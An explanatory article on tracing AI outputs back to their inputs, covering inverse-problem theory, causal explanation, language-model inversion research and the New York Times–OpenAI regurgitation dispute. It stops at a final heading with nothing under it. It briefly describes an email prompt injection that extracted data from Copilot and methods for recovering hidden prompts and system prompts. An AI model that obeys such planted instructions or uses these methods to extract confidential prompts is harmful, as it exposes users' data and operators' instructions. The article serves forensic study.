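# Which Explanation to Trust When Many Inputs Could Have Produced an Output

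## Why one output can have many explanations

People who investigate failures of AI systems usually start from an output, such as a leaked address or a false accusation, and try to find what in the input led to it. A *candidate cause* is an input, or part of an input, that could account for the output. Investigators often have several candidate causes and no obvious way to choose among them.

Suppose an email assistant has sent a customer's home address to a stranger. The assistant is built on a language model, a system that generates text in response to a text input called a prompt. An auditor has a copy of the email and, through testing, has found three inputs that would each make the assistant write it: a plain request from an employee, a request disguised as a delivery query, and an incoming message with an instruction hidden in it. Hidden instructions like this, known as prompt injections,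 work on real products. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how security testers extracted sensitive data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the user's knowledge by putting malicious instructions in an email. But the other two inputs would produce the leaked email just as well, and nothing in it indicates which of the three was used.

### What the auditor might be asking

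*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) credits the researchers Schneider and Breitinger with framing the basic forensic problem as whether an AI system caused the event and, if so, what triggered the action. "What triggered the action?" can mean at least three things. The auditor may want to know which input the assistant actually received, which part of a known input made the difference, or, to understand the assistant's behaviour more generally, which inputs would produce an email like this one.

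The evidence for what an assistant received is a record. Ezell and colleagues argue that investigators need activity logs (including the user's prompts), documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools it used. Public incident databases mostly lack this material, since reporting is voluntary and the useful parts are sensitive. The operator may lack it too. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic analysis of an AI agent called OpenClaw, notes that no lasting copy exists of the context window, the full text that the model processed when it acted. The agent's memory and settings may also have changed by the time anyone examines them. If no record survives, the question of what the assistant received may be *underdetermined*, meaning that the available evidence cannot decide between rival answers.

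Suppose the log does survive and shows that the input contained both an employee's request and a hidden instruction, but not which of them affected the output. To find out, the auditor has to delete the hidden instruction, run the assistant again, and see whether the assistant still sends the address. One run is probably not enough, because language models commonly pick their words partly at random and can respond differently to the same input. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* concludes for this reason that even a complete reconstruction of the inputs cannot guarantee a unique explanation.

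Finding out which inputs would produce such an email in general takes a search. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, write down the thing to search for as a set:

S = {x : f(x) is in B}

Here f is the model, x is an input and B is the group of outputs of interest, say all emails that contain the address. For a neural network this set is usually far too irregular to describe, so Chen and colleagues look for a simpler region A of inputs that comes close to it. They score a region by multiplying two shares: the share of inputs inside A whose outputs fall in B, and the share of inputs outside A whose outputs do not. If 95% of the inputs in a region lead to a leak, but 40% of those outside it do as well, the score is 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. The region is a good description of one route to the leak and misses the others. (Their method assumes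 a model that always gives the same output for the same input, so it doesn't carry over directly to chatbots that choose words at random.)

People can easily mistake evidence about one of these questions for an answer to another. Finding a prompt through a search proves that the assistant could leak the address in response to it, but only a record can provide evidence of whether anyone ever typed that prompt.

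### Inverse problems

Working back from an observed result to what produced it is an *inverse problem*. Mathematicians studied such problems long before there were language models, and much of the theory comes from imaging. A CT scanner, for example, sends X-rays through a body from many directions and measures how much each beam weakens; software then has to work out what the inside of the body looks like. In the usual notation the task is to find u from

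y = Au

where u is the unknown, A is the forward process that turns causes into results, and y is the data. Real data also contain noise, so the investigator normally has y = Au + n.

In 1902, the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard set out three conditions for a problem to be *well-posed*: a solution must exist, it must be unique, and it must be stable. Stable means that the solution changes continuously with the data, so a small enough error in the data changes the answer only slightly. A problem that fails any of these conditions is *ill-posed*. Schönlieb and Shumaylov (2025), in *Data-driven approaches to inverse problems*, observe that the great majority of practical inverse problems in science and engineering are ill-posed, and they show how each condition can fail.

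Existence fails when noise changes the data into something the forward process could not have produced. An auditor could face this with a badly retyped quotation, since perhaps no input leads to exactly that text. Uniqueness fails when there are more unknowns than equations, or more generally when the forward process is not *injective*, meaning it sends two different inputs to the same output. *Bayesian inference for inverse problems* gives the example of a blurring process that turns three different input signals into practically indistinguishable outputs. Better measurement would help at least a little there, but it does not help in every case. In *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems*, Bednarski and Roith (2025) describe a technique for imaging very small objects that records only the intensity of scattered light. Moving the object sideways does not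 change the intensity pattern, so even a perfect recording cannot reveal where the object was.

The choice of model can also be uncertain. Many models of a given kind may have errors within a small margin of the best one's. Statisticians call this collection a *Rashomon set*, and its models may support different explanations of the same case.

### Same data, different answers

A very small example shows what people do about non-uniqueness. A system takes two numbers, adds them, and outputs 10. What were the numbers? All the auditor has is

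x₁ + x₂ = 10

and infinitely many pairs fit. To get a single answer the auditor has to add something. *Regularization* is the general name for this: an added preference that picks one solution among many.

One common rule is to choose the pair with the smallest sum of squares, x₁² + x₂². Substituting x₂ = 10 − x₁ gives 2x₁² − 20x₁ + 100, which is lowest at x₁ = 5, so the answer is (5, 5). *What Inverse Problems Can Be Solved Using Neural Networks?* (Leonov and Lukyanenko, 2026) applies the same rule to x + y = 2 and gets (1, 1).

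Another auditor might think that simple causes are more likely and prefer the answer with the fewest non-zero entries. That rule selects both (10, 0) and (0, 10). An explanation is *identifiable* when it is the only one that satisfies the stated criteria, so neither is identifiable under this rule. Finding such answers efficiently is hard in large problems, so practitioners usually minimise the sum of absolute values, |x₁| + |x₂|, which tends to produce answers with many zeros. In this example that leaves even more answers tied, because the sum equals 10 for every pair of non-negative numbers that fits, including (5, 5).

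A third auditor knows that the system's usual input is (8, 0) and looks for the nearest pair that fits. The shortest path to the line x₁ + x₂ = 10 adds the same amount to both numbers. The sum must rise from 8 to 10, so the auditor adds 1 to each and gets (9, 1).

The output was 10 every time, and only the preference changed. That preference is additional information, which, as *Inverse Problems in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2009) stresses, one cannot derive from the data or from the forward process. The number 10 gives no reason to think that (8, 0) is usual. The third auditor might have learned that from logs of earlier inputs, in which case the preference is only as reliable as those logs.

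When the data are noisy, it makes little sense to insist on a perfect fit. Analysts then minimise the misfit plus a penalty, with a number α that sets the penalty's weight:

(x₁ + x₂ − 10)² + α[(x₁ − 8)² + x₂²]

With α close to zero, the answer is close to (9, 1), which adds up to 10. With α = 1, it is about (8.67, 0.67), which adds up to only 9.33. The added preference has moved the answer away from the observed output, so choosing α means deciding how much mismatch to allow.

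We can also explain this in terms of probability. The *prior* is the probability of a candidate cause before the auditor takes the output into account, and the *posterior* is its probability afterwards. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability that the candidate would produce the output. Suppose that only two candidates remain for the leaked address. The hidden instruction has a prior of 0.1 and would produce the email 90% of the time, while the delivery query has a prior of 0.9 and would produce it 30% of the time. The products are 0.09 and 0.27, so the posteriors are 25% and 75%. The output has made the hidden instruction more likely than it was before, but the delivery query is still the more likely cause. If both candidates were certain to produce the email, the posteriors would equal the priors.

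The two approaches can give the same answer. Bednarski and Roith show that if the noise and the prior both follow bell curves, the most probable answer is the one that minimises a misfit plus a squared-distance penalty, as in the formula above. A penalty can therefore amount to an assumption about which causes are common, even when nobody has stated it.

Sometimes there is no explicit penalty to inspect. In *Deep neural network yields regularization for ill-posed inverse problems*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) represent the unknown with a neural network and enlarge it only until its solution fits the data to within the noise. Limiting the network's size serves the same purpose as a penalty. Someone who used such a tool without knowing its design would get one answer and might not realise that a built-in preference had helped select it.

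### Unique and still unstable

More data can make an answer unique without making it trustworthy. Suppose the auditor of the adding system obtains a second reading:

x₁ + 1.001x₂ = 10.005

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves 0.001x₂ = 0.005, so x₂ = 5 and the answer is (5, 5), with no preference needed. But if the second reading should have been 10.010, then x₂ = 10 and the answer is (0, 10). An error of one part in two thousand moves all of x₁'s contribution to x₂.

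*Toward Well-Posed Problems in the Social Sciences* (2026) distinguishes this situation from one in which the equations have no unique solution. The relevant measure is the *condition number*, roughly the largest factor by which a relative error in the data can grow in the answer. For these two equations it is about 4,000. A purist would call the problem ill-conditioned instead of ill-posed, because a small enough error in the data changes the answer only slightly, which satisfies Hadamard's third condition. The distinction may not matter much to someone with real data and real errors.

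Some problems fail the condition outright. Bednarski and Roith give the example of recovering a curve's slope from measurements of the curve. A ripple only 0.001 high, with 1,000 waves per unit of length, leaves the curve looking unchanged but changes the slope by as much as 6.3. Finer ripples of the same height increase the error without limit.

A preference that selects a unique explanation doesn't necessarily make that explanation stable. Leonov and Lukyanenko consider a system of two equations in which the second unknown has a coefficient of exactly zero. The smallest-square rule gives a definite answer by setting that unknown to zero. But if the coefficient in the auditor's copy is 0.0001 instead, the rule multiplies the second piece of data by 10,000. They rely on Bakushinsky's veto, an established result that any method with a theoretical guarantee of stability on an ill-posed problem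 must explicitly use the size of the errors in the data. An auditor therefore has no such guarantee without knowing how accurate a reconstruction is.

### Terms for explanations and causes

Researchers who explain AI outputs use several kinds of explanation, and the differences matter because each answers a slightly different question.

A *counterfactual explanation* states a change to the input that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the standard example of an applicant who was denied a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. The paper adds that several such statements can be true of one decision.

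*Feature attribution* gives each part of an input a score for its share in the output. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, work with a toy rule that says yes when

0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ ≥ 0.5

where each x is 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is absent. With all three present the total is 0.6, and a simple attribution would give the features 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Language models are harder, because each word that the model generates becomes part of the input for the next. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) criticises methods that add up only the prompt's direct influence on each word and so miss the influence that passes through text the model wrote along the way.

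*Ablation* means removing or replacing one part of an input or a model and observing what changes. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) had language models rate the risk of prompts from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages, such as a request for illegal advice. Deleting one passage and asking for the rating again is an ablation.

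A *necessary cause* is one without which the effect would not have happened; lawyers know it as a but-for cause. A *sufficient cause* is enough to bring the effect about whatever else is the case. In the toy rule from Mothilal and colleagues, with all three features present, x₁ is necessary: take it away and the total drops to 0.2. Taking away x₂ leaves 0.5, which still passes, so x₂ is not necessary. But if x₃ had been absent to begin with, taking away x₂ would have left 0.4, and x₂ would have been necessary after all. No feature is sufficient alone. The pair x₁ and x₂ is sufficient, and so is the pair x₁ and x₃. (The extreme case, in which two causes are each sufficient alone for the same effect, is *overdetermination*.)

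In logic, if x is sufficient for y, then y is by definition necessary for x. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) warns that causes do not reverse like this. Rain may be a sufficient cause of a wet street, but the wet street is not a necessary cause of the rain, because it does not cause the rain at all. The paper also defines both kinds of cause in terms of probability. The degree to which x is a necessary cause of y is the probability that, in cases where both occurred, y would not have occurred without x. The degree to which x is a sufficient cause of y is the probability that, in cases where neither occurred, y would have occurred if x had been introduced.

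In practice, necessity and sufficiency can point to different inputs. Pawar and colleagues also had models match clients with financial advisors and name the three client details that mattered most. They ranked those details by necessity (how often changing one altered the choice) and by sufficiency (how often keeping one and blanking the rest preserved it). On a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, the two rankings scored only 0.18 to 0.35 for agreement, depending on the model.

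Explanation methods can disagree widely about which inputs matter most. Mothilal and colleagues applied several methods to a model that predicted hospital admission from more than 200 features. DiCE, which generates counterfactuals, ranked triage information highest. LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour near one input, ranked the patient's main complaint highest. SHAP, which divides credit among the features using a rule from game theory, ranked demographic features highest.

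## Recovering the prompt behind a language model's text

An auditor who has no log of the prompt a language model received has to infer it from other evidence, a task researchers call *language model inversion*. The auditor might have the numbers the model computed internally as it processed the prompt, the probabilities it gave to possible next words, or only the finished text. The internal numbers can be enough to recover the prompt exactly, but the text usually isn't.

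This difference comes from how a model turns a prompt into text. It splits the prompt into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these lists. In a *decoder-only transformer*, the design behind most chatbots, each position can draw on earlier positions but not later ones. A position's *hidden state* is its list after a given layer. The model uses the last position's final hidden state to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

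### Why two prompts almost never share a hidden state

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost never end in the same hidden state, even though some of the operations inside a transformer discard information. Layer normalization, for example, shifts and rescales a list of numbers to a standard average and spread, so (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) come out practically the same.

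Their theorem concerns decoder-only transformers with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. Every component has to be *real-analytic*, which means smooth enough to equal a power series around each point. The parameters θ start at random values from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve, and training consists of any finite number T of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Then, with probability one,

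s ≠ s′ implies r(s; θ_T) ≠ r(s′; θ_T)

where s and s′ are prompts and r is the final hidden state at the last position. In other words, the function from prompts to hidden states is injective.

To prove this, Nikolaou and colleagues first take a single pair of prompts and look for the parameter settings at which the two collide. They define

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

which is the squared distance between the two states and equals zero only in a collision. Combining real-analytic functions gives another real-analytic function, so h is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of *measure zero*, a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper.

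A single parameter setting that gives the two prompts different last states rules out the first possibility, and such a setting is not hard to construct. If the prompts differ in their last token, one can switch off the rest of the network so that the last state depends only on that token and its position. If they differ earlier, one can make an attention head (a component that carries information between positions) attend almost entirely to the first position where they differ.

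A toy model with a single parameter shows why collisions are unlikely. Suppose the model gives one prompt the state θ and another the state θ². These are equal only if θ is exactly 0 or 1, and a number drawn from a bell curve has probability zero of being either. A real model has a vast but finite number of prompt pairs, so if the parameter values that make each pair collide have zero volume, all of them together do too.

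Training could undermine this if it pulled many different starting points into the same collision. In the toy model, a training step that rounded θ to the nearest whole number would do so, because it would send everything between 0.5 and 1.5 to 1. Gradient descent doesn't do this. A step moves θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training loss and η is the step size. This function is also real-analytic, and it is locally invertible except on a set of measure zero. It can therefore stretch or bend a region of parameter space, but it cannot reduce the region's volume to zero. Each step keeps the distribution of the parameters continuous, so it is still continuous after any finite number of steps.

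Someone could still build a model with collisions on purpose, by giving two tokens the same starting numbers, for example. A more practical worry is that the theorem is about real numbers, which have unlimited digits, while computers store only a few. Von Strauss (2025) points out in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* that parameters of finite precision form a grid of separate points, to which the argument about volume does not strictly apply. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether actual models have collisions.

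### How far apart the states are

Nikolaou and colleagues ran 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, general web text and code repositories through six language models. They compared the last hidden states of all pairs of prompts, about five billion, and found no collisions, which they defined as distances below 10⁻⁶. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, a thousand times the threshold, and 0.62 apart after the last.

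They then looked where collisions seemed most likely. They took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the results, as many as 343 billion pairs for one model. Again they found no collisions. This is still a tiny sample of the possible pairs, since one-token prompts alone make over 34 billion with the vocabulary of Gemma 3 1B. But it is good evidence that collisions are rare, and an auditor comparing a handful of candidate prompts needs little more than that.

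It also matters how close together the states of different prompts can be. Von Strauss measured this in two ways in models from the Llama 3 and Qwen families. The *separation margin* is the distance from a prompt's state to its nearest neighbour, taken at the worst 1% of prompts. The *co-Lipschitz constant* is the distance between two prompts' states divided by the number of tokens in which the prompts differ, also taken at the worst 1%. If two prompts differ in four tokens and their states are 2 apart, the ratio is 0.5. This ratio tended to fall as prompts grew from 16 to 512 tokens. In the hardest cases, then, changing a token tends to move the state less in a long prompt than in a short one.

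Rounding the numbers in a hidden state can erase faint traces of the prompt. Engineers often round numbers to save memory, which they call *quantization*. When von Strauss rounded the hidden states to 8 bits per number (256 levels), no two prompts ended up with the same hidden state. At 4 bits (16 levels), 1,713 pairs did in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers.

Rounding to multiples of δ changes each number by at most δ/2, so it moves a state of d numbers by at most √d × δ/2. Two states more than √d × δ apart therefore cannot merge. The states of this Llama model have 4,096 numbers, so √d is 64. With a δ of 0.01, the threshold is 0.64, and two states 0.65 apart cannot merge.

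Rounding the model's parameters seems to do less harm. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the parameters of several models to 4 and to 8 bits and found no collisions, probably because rounding the parameters produces a slightly different model that still computes finely graded states. The theorem covers neither kind of rounding, so an auditor who relies on stored states would need to know which numbers the operator rounded, and how coarsely.

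### Recovering a prompt one token at a time

Even when we know that only one prompt fits, we still need a way to find it. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, uses the fact that each hidden state depends only on the tokens up to that position.

Suppose the vocabulary has three words, a, b and c, and that each hidden state is a single number. The unknown prompt is "a b". The auditor has the model and the two recorded states, 0.42 and 0.63, and starts by trying each word in the first position:

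| Words tried | State at the last word |
|---|---|
| a | 0.42 |
| b | 0.77 |
| c | 0.15 |

Only a matches 0.42. The auditor keeps it and tries each word in the second position:

| Words tried | State at the last word |
|---|---|
| a a | 0.30 |
| a b | 0.63 |
| a c | 0.91 |

The second word is b, and the prompt is complete. This method takes at most six trials, while there are nine possible two-word prompts. For a ten-token prompt and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size of Mistral 7B's, it takes at most 320,000 trials, while there are about 10⁴⁵ possible prompts.

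SIPIT also uses gradients to guess which tokens to try first. On Mistral 7B it tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary, or some 60 tokens, for each position. On GPT-2 Small it recovered all 100 twenty-token prompts exactly, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order took over an hour.

SIPIT still finds the right token if the error in the recorded state is less than half the smallest distance between candidate states. In the second table the smallest distance is 0.28, between 0.63 and 0.91, so any error below 0.14 is harmless. An error of 0.15 could change 0.63 to 0.78, which is closer to 0.91, and the auditor would wrongly choose c. This limit on the error is an example of the stability condition from the theory of inverse problems.

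Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested the released SIPIT code on GPT-2 Small and also recovered all 100 of their ten-token prompts, at 0.65 seconds per token. Their own method is slower and reached 97.5% at its most thorough setting. At a faster setting, most of its mistakes were on very common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma, whose representations lie close together. It was much more reliable on names, technical terms and digits, which are often the details an investigation depends on.

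They also found that a recovery can be checked without the original prompt by running the recovered tokens through the model and comparing the resulting states with the recorded ones. The total error stayed around 10⁻¹¹ for correct recoveries, but a single wrong token made it about ten orders of magnitude larger by the end of the prompt. Since only one prompt should fit the states, a match this close is very strong evidence that the recovery is correct.

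However, SIPIT needs the model's parameters and the hidden states at every position. In principle the last state alone determines the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work. Hidden states also take up a lot of space, with 4,096 numbers per token for a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and an operator who did not keep the prompt probably did not keep them either. They might remain in a cache, or where several computers run a model together and pass states to one another.

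### What is lost when the model writes

The next-token probabilities that a model computes from its last hidden state also identify the prompt. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) extend the theorem to these probabilities in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, with a small change to the proof. The probabilities are also a real-analytic function of the parameters, so the proof again needs only one parameter setting that gives two different prompts different probabilities. Hu et al. choose a setting in which the two prompts have different most likely next tokens. The caveat about finite precision still applies.

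The software then picks a token, and most of this information is lost. In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the example of "3-1" and "1+1", which both lead to "2". Suppose the model gives "2" a probability of 0.97 after the first prompt and 0.98 after the second. The probabilities differ, as the theorem requires, but a person who sees only the "2" cannot tell which prompt produced it.

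Many prompts can produce the same reply even without randomness. If a model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and always picks the most likely one, it has about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token prompts but only about 3 × 10²² possible five-token replies, so on average more than 10²² prompts share each reply. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish that nobody would type. That is a good reason to ignore them, but it relies on knowledge about people, not on the reply.

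### What trained inverters recover

Even so, some prompts are much better guesses than others. To find the better guesses, researchers run a model on many known prompts, record its outputs, and train a second model, called an inverter, to predict each prompt from its output.

In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) were the first to recover prompts from next-token probabilities. Their inverter received the probabilities of all 32,000 tokens at a single step and recovered 27% of prompts to Llama 2 7B exactly. It recovered 23% for the chat version, and an inverter given only sampled text recovered none.

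Much of the extra information is in the probabilities of unlikely tokens. When Morris and colleagues replaced one word of a passage with a synonym, the effect on the most likely next tokens could disappear later in the passage. Small differences remained in the probabilities of the unlikely ones, but these differences leave almost no trace in sampled text.

Some providers hide the probabilities but let users add a bonus to any token's score. A user can raise the bonus until the token becomes the model's first choice, then calculate how likely the token was without the bonus. This requires a live service with the hidden prompt still in place, so it would not help an auditor who has only an old email.

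Parts of a prompt may affect the output only after several words. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, therefore gave their inverter the probabilities from up to 64 steps. This table compares results for Llama 2 7B Chat. System prompts are the standing instructions a developer gives a model.

| What the inverter received | Tested by | Kind of prompt | Recovered exactly |
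|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, 1 step | Morris and colleagues | Mixed instructions | 23% |
| Probabilities, 64 steps | Nazir and colleagues | Mixed instructions | 51% |
| Probabilities, 64 steps | Nazir and colleagues | Requests for code | 60% |
| Probabilities, 64 steps | Nazir and colleagues | Human-written chat messages | 13% |
| Text only | Nazir and colleagues | Mixed instructions | 21% |
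| Text only | Ye and colleagues | User prompts from eight datasets | 10% |
| Text only | Ye and colleagues | System prompts | 0.4% |

These rates depend heavily on the test, and also on the model. The 21% comes from an older text-only method called output2prompt, which recovered only 4% of user prompts when Ye and colleagues trained and tested it on their own datasets. With the same settings, Nazir and colleagues recovered 45% of prompts to Llama 2 Chat but 33% of prompts to the newer Llama 3 Instruct. All of these models are small by today's standards, and the rates may not carry over to current ones.

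Recovered prompts often had the right meaning even when the wording was wrong. Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how faithful their results were, and the scores averaged 74 out of 100 for user prompts and 94 for system prompts. A prompt recovered this way could establish that somebody had asked about a delivery, but not whether the request contained a particular sentence, which may be all that matters in a case of suspected prompt injection.

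A more recent paper, *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026), trains the inverter to write backwards. It has the target model generate text starting from every token in its vocabulary, reverses the order of the tokens, and trains an inverter to continue the reversed text, so that the inverter can start from a reply and work back towards the prompt. After further training on 400 real prompts, the inverter got an "exact match" score of 64.8 on 100 test prompts to Qwen3-0.6B Chat, against 25.4 for output2prompt. On replies from Llama 2 7B Chat it scored 17.

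However, the 64.8 cannot be the percentage of prompts that the inverter recovered word for word. Each perfect recovery scores 100 for token overlap, so the average overlap would have to be at least 64.8, but it was 63.6. The score is therefore not comparable with the percentages in the table. The method does seem better than output2prompt at recovering wording, though output2prompt did slightly better on similarity of meaning.

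A measure of shared phrases fell from 63 to 26 when Suhail and colleagues used a different set of prompts for the further training. An inverter learns both what prompts usually look like and how the model responds to them, and it fills gaps in the evidence with what it has learned.

In one of their examples, the inverter produced seven widely different prompts from a single reply with advice on finding out competitors' prices. One was the real prompt, and the others included questions about market research and marketing tactics. Running the candidates through the model is not a reliable way to choose among them, because Suhail and colleagues found that inexact prompts often led to very similar replies. A matching reply shows only that a candidate is still possible, whereas a match on hidden states is close to proof.

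### Weighing candidate prompts

Bayes' rule can rank the candidates that remain, as it did with the two for the leaked address. For a prompt x and a text y,

p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) × p(x)

The middle term, the *likelihood*, is the probability that the model writes y when it receives x. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) describes the search for prompts in these terms and gives a harmless example. A request to repeat the words "over the lazy dog" would produce that text, and so would the prompt "The quick brown fox jumps", which the model would continue.

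Suppose the request to repeat has a likelihood of 0.9 and a prior of 10⁻¹², and the fox prompt has a likelihood of 0.8 and a prior of 10⁻⁹. (These numbers are invented. Real priors would also be tiny, because there are so many possible prompts.) The products are

- request to repeat: 0.9 × 10⁻¹² = 9 × 10⁻¹³
- fox prompt: 0.8 × 10⁻⁹ = 8 × 10⁻¹⁰

and the fox prompt wins by about 890 to 1. Now suppose that the model runs in a language-learning app, where people ask it to repeat phrases all day. The request to repeat might then have a prior of 10⁻⁹ and the fox prompt one of 10⁻¹¹. The products become 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 8 × 10⁻¹², and the request to repeat wins by about 110 to 1.

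The text and the model are the same in both cases. Together they favour the request to repeat by only 9 to 8, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on the prior, which acts as regularization here.

Li and colleagues use the probability that the model assigns to the prompt as a piece of text. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can calculate this, and it gets rid of the gibberish. But it measures how likely the words are in general, not how often people send them to a particular assistant. Logs of other conversations with that assistant would be a better guide if the circumstances were similar.

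Even good logs could mislead an auditor who suspects an attack. Attacks are rare in ordinary use, and an attacker may choose odd wording on purpose, so a prior based on ordinary use will tend to favour innocent explanations. (How ordinary a prompt has to be is also in dispute between The New York Times and OpenAI.)

An auditor without a convincing prior can still report the ratio of priors at which the ranking would change. In the example, the fox prompt is the more probable cause whenever its prior is more than 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 times that of the request to repeat. Readers can then judge whether a ratio above 1.125 is plausible.

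The result also depends on how one groups the prompts, because a request for repetition can be worded in many ways. If 1,000 different wordings each had a prior of 10⁻¹² and a likelihood of 0.9, their products would add up to 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, slightly more than the fox prompt's 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. A request to repeat would then be the more probable kind of prompt, even though the fox prompt would still be the most probable single prompt. Auditors usually care more about the kind, for example whether an instruction came from an employee or an attacker.

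More text from the same prompt can reduce the influence of the prior. Hu and colleagues consider a model that answers many queries under one hidden system prompt. For any candidate prompt s, one can average −log p(reply | query, s) over the replies, and this average is low if the replies are probable under s. They show that as the number of replies grows without bound, the average approaches a constant plus a measure of how far the candidate's probabilities are from the real prompt's. The real prompt therefore has the lowest average in the limit and, by the injectivity theorem, almost surely no other prompt ties with it.

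Suppose the real prompt makes the model answer "yes" to a question 60% of the time, and a rival prompt does so 50% of the time. One "yes" favours the real prompt by only 6 to 5. But after 1,000 independent answers, 600 of them "yes", the evidence favours it by more than 500 million to 1, which is enough to overcome most priors.

That calculation compares two prompts the auditor already has. Finding the real one among all possible prompts is much harder, and Hu and colleagues say they do not know how to do this search perfectly. Ye and colleagues gave their inverter replies to eight different queries for each system prompt and still recovered only 0.4% of the prompts exactly. An auditor who has one email written by an assistant, and no record of its prompt, has only a single sample.

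## The New York Times and OpenAI: which prompts count as evidence

When The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, it attached a collection of ChatGPT-style outputs to its complaint as Exhibit J. The Times's side wrote the prompts that produced these outputs, so nobody has to infer them. The dispute is about whether such prompts are evidence of anything that matters in court.

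Exhibit J contains 100 passages from OpenAI's GPT-4 that match Times articles. The Times gave the model the beginning of an article, and the model continued it, often word for word. Lawyers in the case call this *regurgitation*.

OpenAI replied in a February 2024 motion to dismiss, arguing that the Times had used deceptive prompts that broke the terms of use, had fed the model parts of the articles it wanted reproduced, and had needed tens of thousands of attempts. On a web page it still updates, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI maintains that people do not use ChatGPT this way.

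Ian Crosby, a lawyer for the Times, responded that what OpenAI called hacking was simply using OpenAI's products to look for evidence of copying. The Times added in a brief that it had prompted the model with the first few words or sentences of its articles, and that OpenAI did not deny copying Times articles to train its models. If the exhibit is meant to prove that the model learned the articles, it doesn't matter much whether an ordinary user would type the same prompts.

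### What a successful prompt proves

The Times's argument works if the model could not have produced the rest of an article by guessing. Suppose, generously, that a model could correctly guess each next word of an article it had never seen 90% of the time. The chance of guessing 100 words in a row would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.000027. In 30,000 attempts we would expect 0.8 such passages, so a single 100-word match would be weak evidence. For 300 words, the chance falls to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, so even 30,000 attempts would almost certainly not produce a match. OpenAI's point about the number of attempts is therefore a good objection only to short matches.

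Even a long match does not show where the model learned the text. OpenAI pointed out in its motion that nearly all of the passages also appeared on other public websites, so the model might have learned an article from a copy elsewhere.

The number of attempts also matters for judging how hard it is to get an article out of the model. The success rate would be one in 300 if the 100 passages took 30,000 attempts, but one in two if they took 200. The exhibit contains only the successes, so the rate can't be calculated from it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI asked the court for the prompts and outputs used to create the exhibit and for permission to question the Times's consultant under oath. The main outlets following the case do not appear to have reported a ruling.

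Both sides have since run much larger experiments. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), in which the company asks for judgment without a trial, gives these results. (The "works" are the articles over which the publishers are suing.)

| Who ran the test | What they tried | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | Prompts about 710 random works, giving over 68,000 outputs | No regurgitation |
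| OpenAI's expert | Over 9,400 adversarial prompts aimed at 19 works | 2.3% of the text on average |
| Publishers' experts | Over 250 million prompts, some to non-public models or with special settings | Parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works; on average under 4.4% of the text of each of those |

The first and last rows are compatible. If determined experts can extract something from 2.6% of works, a random set of 710 would include about 18 such works, and OpenAI's expert might not have used prompts that extract their text. The experiments suggest that most of the articles are hard to extract, but the Times is suing over roughly six million articles, and 2% of those would be 120,000.

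### The order for 20 million chats

The publishers needed ChatGPT's logs to find out how often ordinary users receive copied articles, and in May 2024 they asked for the logs related to their content. OpenAI replied that it kept old chats in compressed form and could not readily search them, so the two sides negotiated a sample. The publishers first proposed 1.4 billion chats, then asked for 120 million, and then accepted 20 million.

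They then disagreed about how much of the sample OpenAI had to hand over. OpenAI (2025) argued in a court filing that it should search the 20 million chats and hand over only the relevant ones, because even chats without names can contain medical, financial or other private details. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, ordered the company to hand over all of them with identifying details removed. She reasoned that chats with copied articles are relevant to the publishers' claims and the rest to OpenAI's defences. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats*, she also considered the logs relevant to OpenAI's accusation that the Times had manipulated evidence. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders in January 2026, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*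 reports.

### What 20 million chats can show

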